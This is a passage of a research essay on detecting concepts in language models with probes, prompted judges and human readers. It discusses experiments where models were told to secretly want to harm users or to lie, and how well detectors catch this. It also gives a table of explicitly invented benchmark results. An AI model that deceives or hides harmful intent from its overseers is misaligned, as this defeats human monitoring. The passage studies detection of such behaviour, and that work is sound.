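Amram also told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. After filtering out anything suspicious, Amram compared its replies with those of a model that had no such instruction. The base model reached 0.94 over 30 replies, while the prompted classifiers scored 0.48 and 0.36.

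Some of the classifiers failed less completely than their scores suggest. The model that wrote the lists scored 0.02 at telling owl-loving lists from lists written without any instruction. A score that far below 0.5 means it separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped their names. With a few labeled examples, the names could have been reversed, raising the score to 0.98, well above the base model's 0.70. Amram left the scores as they were because the comparison was supposed to use no labels. On secret harm, reversing the worse classifier would raise its score only to 0.64, so the base model would still lead.

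The text alone contains enough information for Amram's method to work. A base model from a different family could detect some of the same signals, and on secret harm it did nearly as well. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise reports recovering an approximation of the teacher's instruction from the lists, even from lists that had not changed the student. A reader can therefore judge these traits from the text by calculating probabilities, but not by just looking at the numbers and answering a question.

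In the one study that looked for the trait in activations, Hadley and Gultepe did not find it. They averaged a model's activations over 512 lists from a teacher with an animal preference and over 512 ordinary lists, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference had no visible relation to the animal. However, they were looking for a direction that meant "owl" and did not train a probe to tell the two sets of lists apart. Such a probe might succeed even if no one could interpret what it had learned.

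### When the subject model has seen the instruction

If the subject model received the hidden instruction, a probe may simply detect that instruction. The prompted lies in *Did you lie?* may have had this problem. For a fair prompting baseline, researchers should also question the subject model with the instruction still in its context.

Goyal, Cen and Ho studied lies of this kind in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). A system prompt told four open-weight models either to be truthful or to deceive, and the models then said whether a statement was true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The detectors, small neural networks trained on labeled replies, received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

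With the most training data, text-only detectors reached AUROCs from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added at most 0.01. But the text-only detectors were weak because their only input was a compressed count of the tokens in each question and reply. A capable judge with accurate information about which statements were true would probably have caught most of these lies, so activations would have added much less.

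The detectors also did badly on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. It was close to 0.5 when models lied by choosing a wrong answer because the question seemed harmful. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may partly have learned to recognize the effect of a prompt asking for deception. A detector that relied on this effect would score well on the original dataset but fail when a model lies for another reason.

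### Activations: labels that a probe can always recover

Researchers can also compute the label from a direction in the activations, as Ji-An and colleagues did in their neurofeedback experiment. This reverses the usual bias, because a probe that uses the same direction is always right and only the reader or the prompted model can make errors.

Singh and colleagues showed that simple word-based classifiers can still predict some of these labels. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) uses 42 internal measures, most designed to have no obvious relation to the text. For some measures, the researchers chose directions in the part of the activations that a separate sentence encoder could not reconstruct from the words.

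Researchers usually test a feature's description by measuring how well a language model can predict the feature's activations from it, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does. The score can also serve as a rough measure of how well readers can judge a direction, since they can't judge one whose best description is no help in predicting its activations.

Problems begin when researchers name the direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 reading vectors for evaluation awareness by wrapping the same tasks in different wording. Two vectors made with the same wording from different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Vectors made with different wordings had an average similarity of 0.375.

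To see what this would do to labels, suppose that activations follow a normal distribution and vary equally in every direction, which is only roughly true. If each vector labels the upper half of the texts as positive, the share of texts on which two vectors agree is

0.5 + arcsin(0.375) / π = 0.62

Two labelers guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. A probe could score perfectly on either set of labels, but it would be hard to call both sets "evaluation awareness".

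### When a probe detects something else

Whichever source the labels come from, a probe can learn an attribute that tends to occur with the concept, as it did with food and service in restaurant reviews. Klein calls such an attribute a nuisance and gives a short proof that AUROC can't reveal it. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for the nuisance. Compare two scores:

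s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5 × N

s₂ assigns 1 or 1.5 to texts with the concept and 0 or 0.5 to texts without it. Every positive still ranks above every negative, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, even though s₂ changes when only the nuisance changes.

Klein also trained probes to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which gender and occupation usually went together. Nearly all the probes did this almost perfectly, but changing only the pronouns, first name and other gendered words in a biography moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the distance between the scores for a typical surgeon and a typical nurse.

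Removing the average difference that gender made within each occupation helped a lot. For Qwen2.5-7B, combining this with a better way of choosing probes reduced the effect from 22% to 3% of that distance, while AUROC fell by only 0.002. Klein chose the probes that best ranked texts in which the usual pairing was reversed, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses. Both steps require labels for the nuisance as well as the concept, so they can't help with a nuisance that nobody has thought of.

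Each source of labels has its own confounds. Records may come from clinics with different cameras, and outcomes correlate with length and difficulty. In hidden-context datasets, the instruction can change the writer's style. Amram's owl-loving model used "I" in 56% of its replies with the instruction and 4% without it. Noël found that a direction with no information about evaluation could reproduce a substantial part of published scores for evaluation awareness, because the test prompts and ordinary prompts differed so much in form.

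| Source | What fixes the label | Can a reader guess it? | Method it tends to favor | Nuisances to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | A file or database | Often, with knowledge or a search | Probes, if the model stored the fact but can't retrieve it | Origin of the record, fame of the subject |
| Outcomes | A later event or a test | Partly, from difficulty and visible errors | Probes for calibration; mixed for ranking | Length, difficulty |
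| Hidden context | The instruction or model behind the text | Sometimes, with many texts or access to probabilities | Probes, if the subject model saw the instruction; otherwise comparing probabilities | Style, format |
| Activations | A chosen direction and threshold | Depends on the direction | Probes, by definition | The wording used to find and name the direction |

### A benchmark that mixes the sources

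Because these sources have different biases, a benchmark could use several of them and report results for each source separately. One version would have 60 concepts, ten each from readers' labels, planted rules, records, outcomes, hidden context and activations. Researchers would choose the concepts before trying any detector and keep a concept even if readers disagreed about it.

Each concept would need 100 labeled examples for training and 400 for testing, half of them positive. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough once the scores are averaged over many concepts. The test examples should also include many cases where the most likely nuisance variable predicts the wrong label. For example, if longer answers usually fail, the test set should include long answers that are correct.

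The researchers would compare at least five detectors: the subject model's own answer, an outside judge, a linear probe, a classifier trained on text embeddings, and a bag-of-words classifier. All five should get the same 100 labels. The probe and the two text classifiers would train on them. For the two prompted models, the researchers would put some of the labeled examples in the prompt and use the rest to choose its wording. They should record answers as probabilities, not just as "yes" or "no", so that they don't mistake a bad cut-off for missing knowledge.

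Detectors should also have equal query budgets. If one detector may combine 30 texts before deciding, all of them should be able to, since combining texts alone raised Amram's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.96. The limit on questions to the subject model should also be the same for every detector.

To measure judgeability, two people with no other part in the study would read a separate set of 200 texts per concept, with a written definition but no labels or search engine. At half a minute per text, this would take about 200 hours in total. The researchers would then group the concepts by the readers' AUROC, for example above 0.85, between 0.65 and 0.85, and below 0.65.

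The table shows invented results for such a benchmark, leaving out the outside judge.

| Readers' AUROC | Concepts | Model's own answer | Probe | Text embedding | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Below 0.65, activation labels | 10 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Below 0.65, other labels | 10 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

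In the second row, the probe scores 8 points higher than the model's own answer but only 1 point higher than the text embedding. Most of its lead over the model's answer would come from the training labels, as it probably did on Hazenoot and colleagues' social and governance themes. In the last row, the probe scores 7 or 8 points higher than both, which would be evidence that the activations contain something that neither asking the model nor training an ordinary text classifier can recover.

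Combining the last two rows would give average scores of 0.80 for the probe and 0.53 for the model's own answer. Most of that 27-point lead would come from concepts that the probe detects by definition, so activation labels need their own row. These labels are still useful for checking how well readers and prompted models do on a concept that is certainly in the activations.

The last row would be the hardest to fill because it requires concepts that readers can't judge and labels that come from outside the activations. Sex in retinal photographs met both conditions, and the instruction a teacher followed when producing a list of numbers comes close. A writer's boredom might also qualify if the writer reported it at the time.
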